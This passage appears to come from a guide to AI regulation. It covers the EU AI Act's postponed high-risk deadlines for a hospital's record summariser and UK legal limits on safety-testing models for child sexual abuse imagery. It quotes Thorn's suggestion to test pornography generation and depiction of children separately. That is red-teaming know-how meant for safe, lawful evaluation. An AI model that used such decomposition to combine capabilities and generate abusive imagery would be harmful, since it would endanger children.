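The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems could also apply to the hospital later. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Whether a record summariser counts as high-risk depends on its purpose, so the hospital should get advice before buying one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written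 when the delay was still a proposal, points out that the delay doesn't directly affect enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

The law can also forbid a test. Ofcom warned in 2024 that making or possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in the UK, so a firm can't test its model by asking for them. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, suggests testing separately whether the model can produce pornography and whether it can depict children. If it can do both, it could probably combine them. A firm should get legal advice before anyone writes a prompt for such a test.
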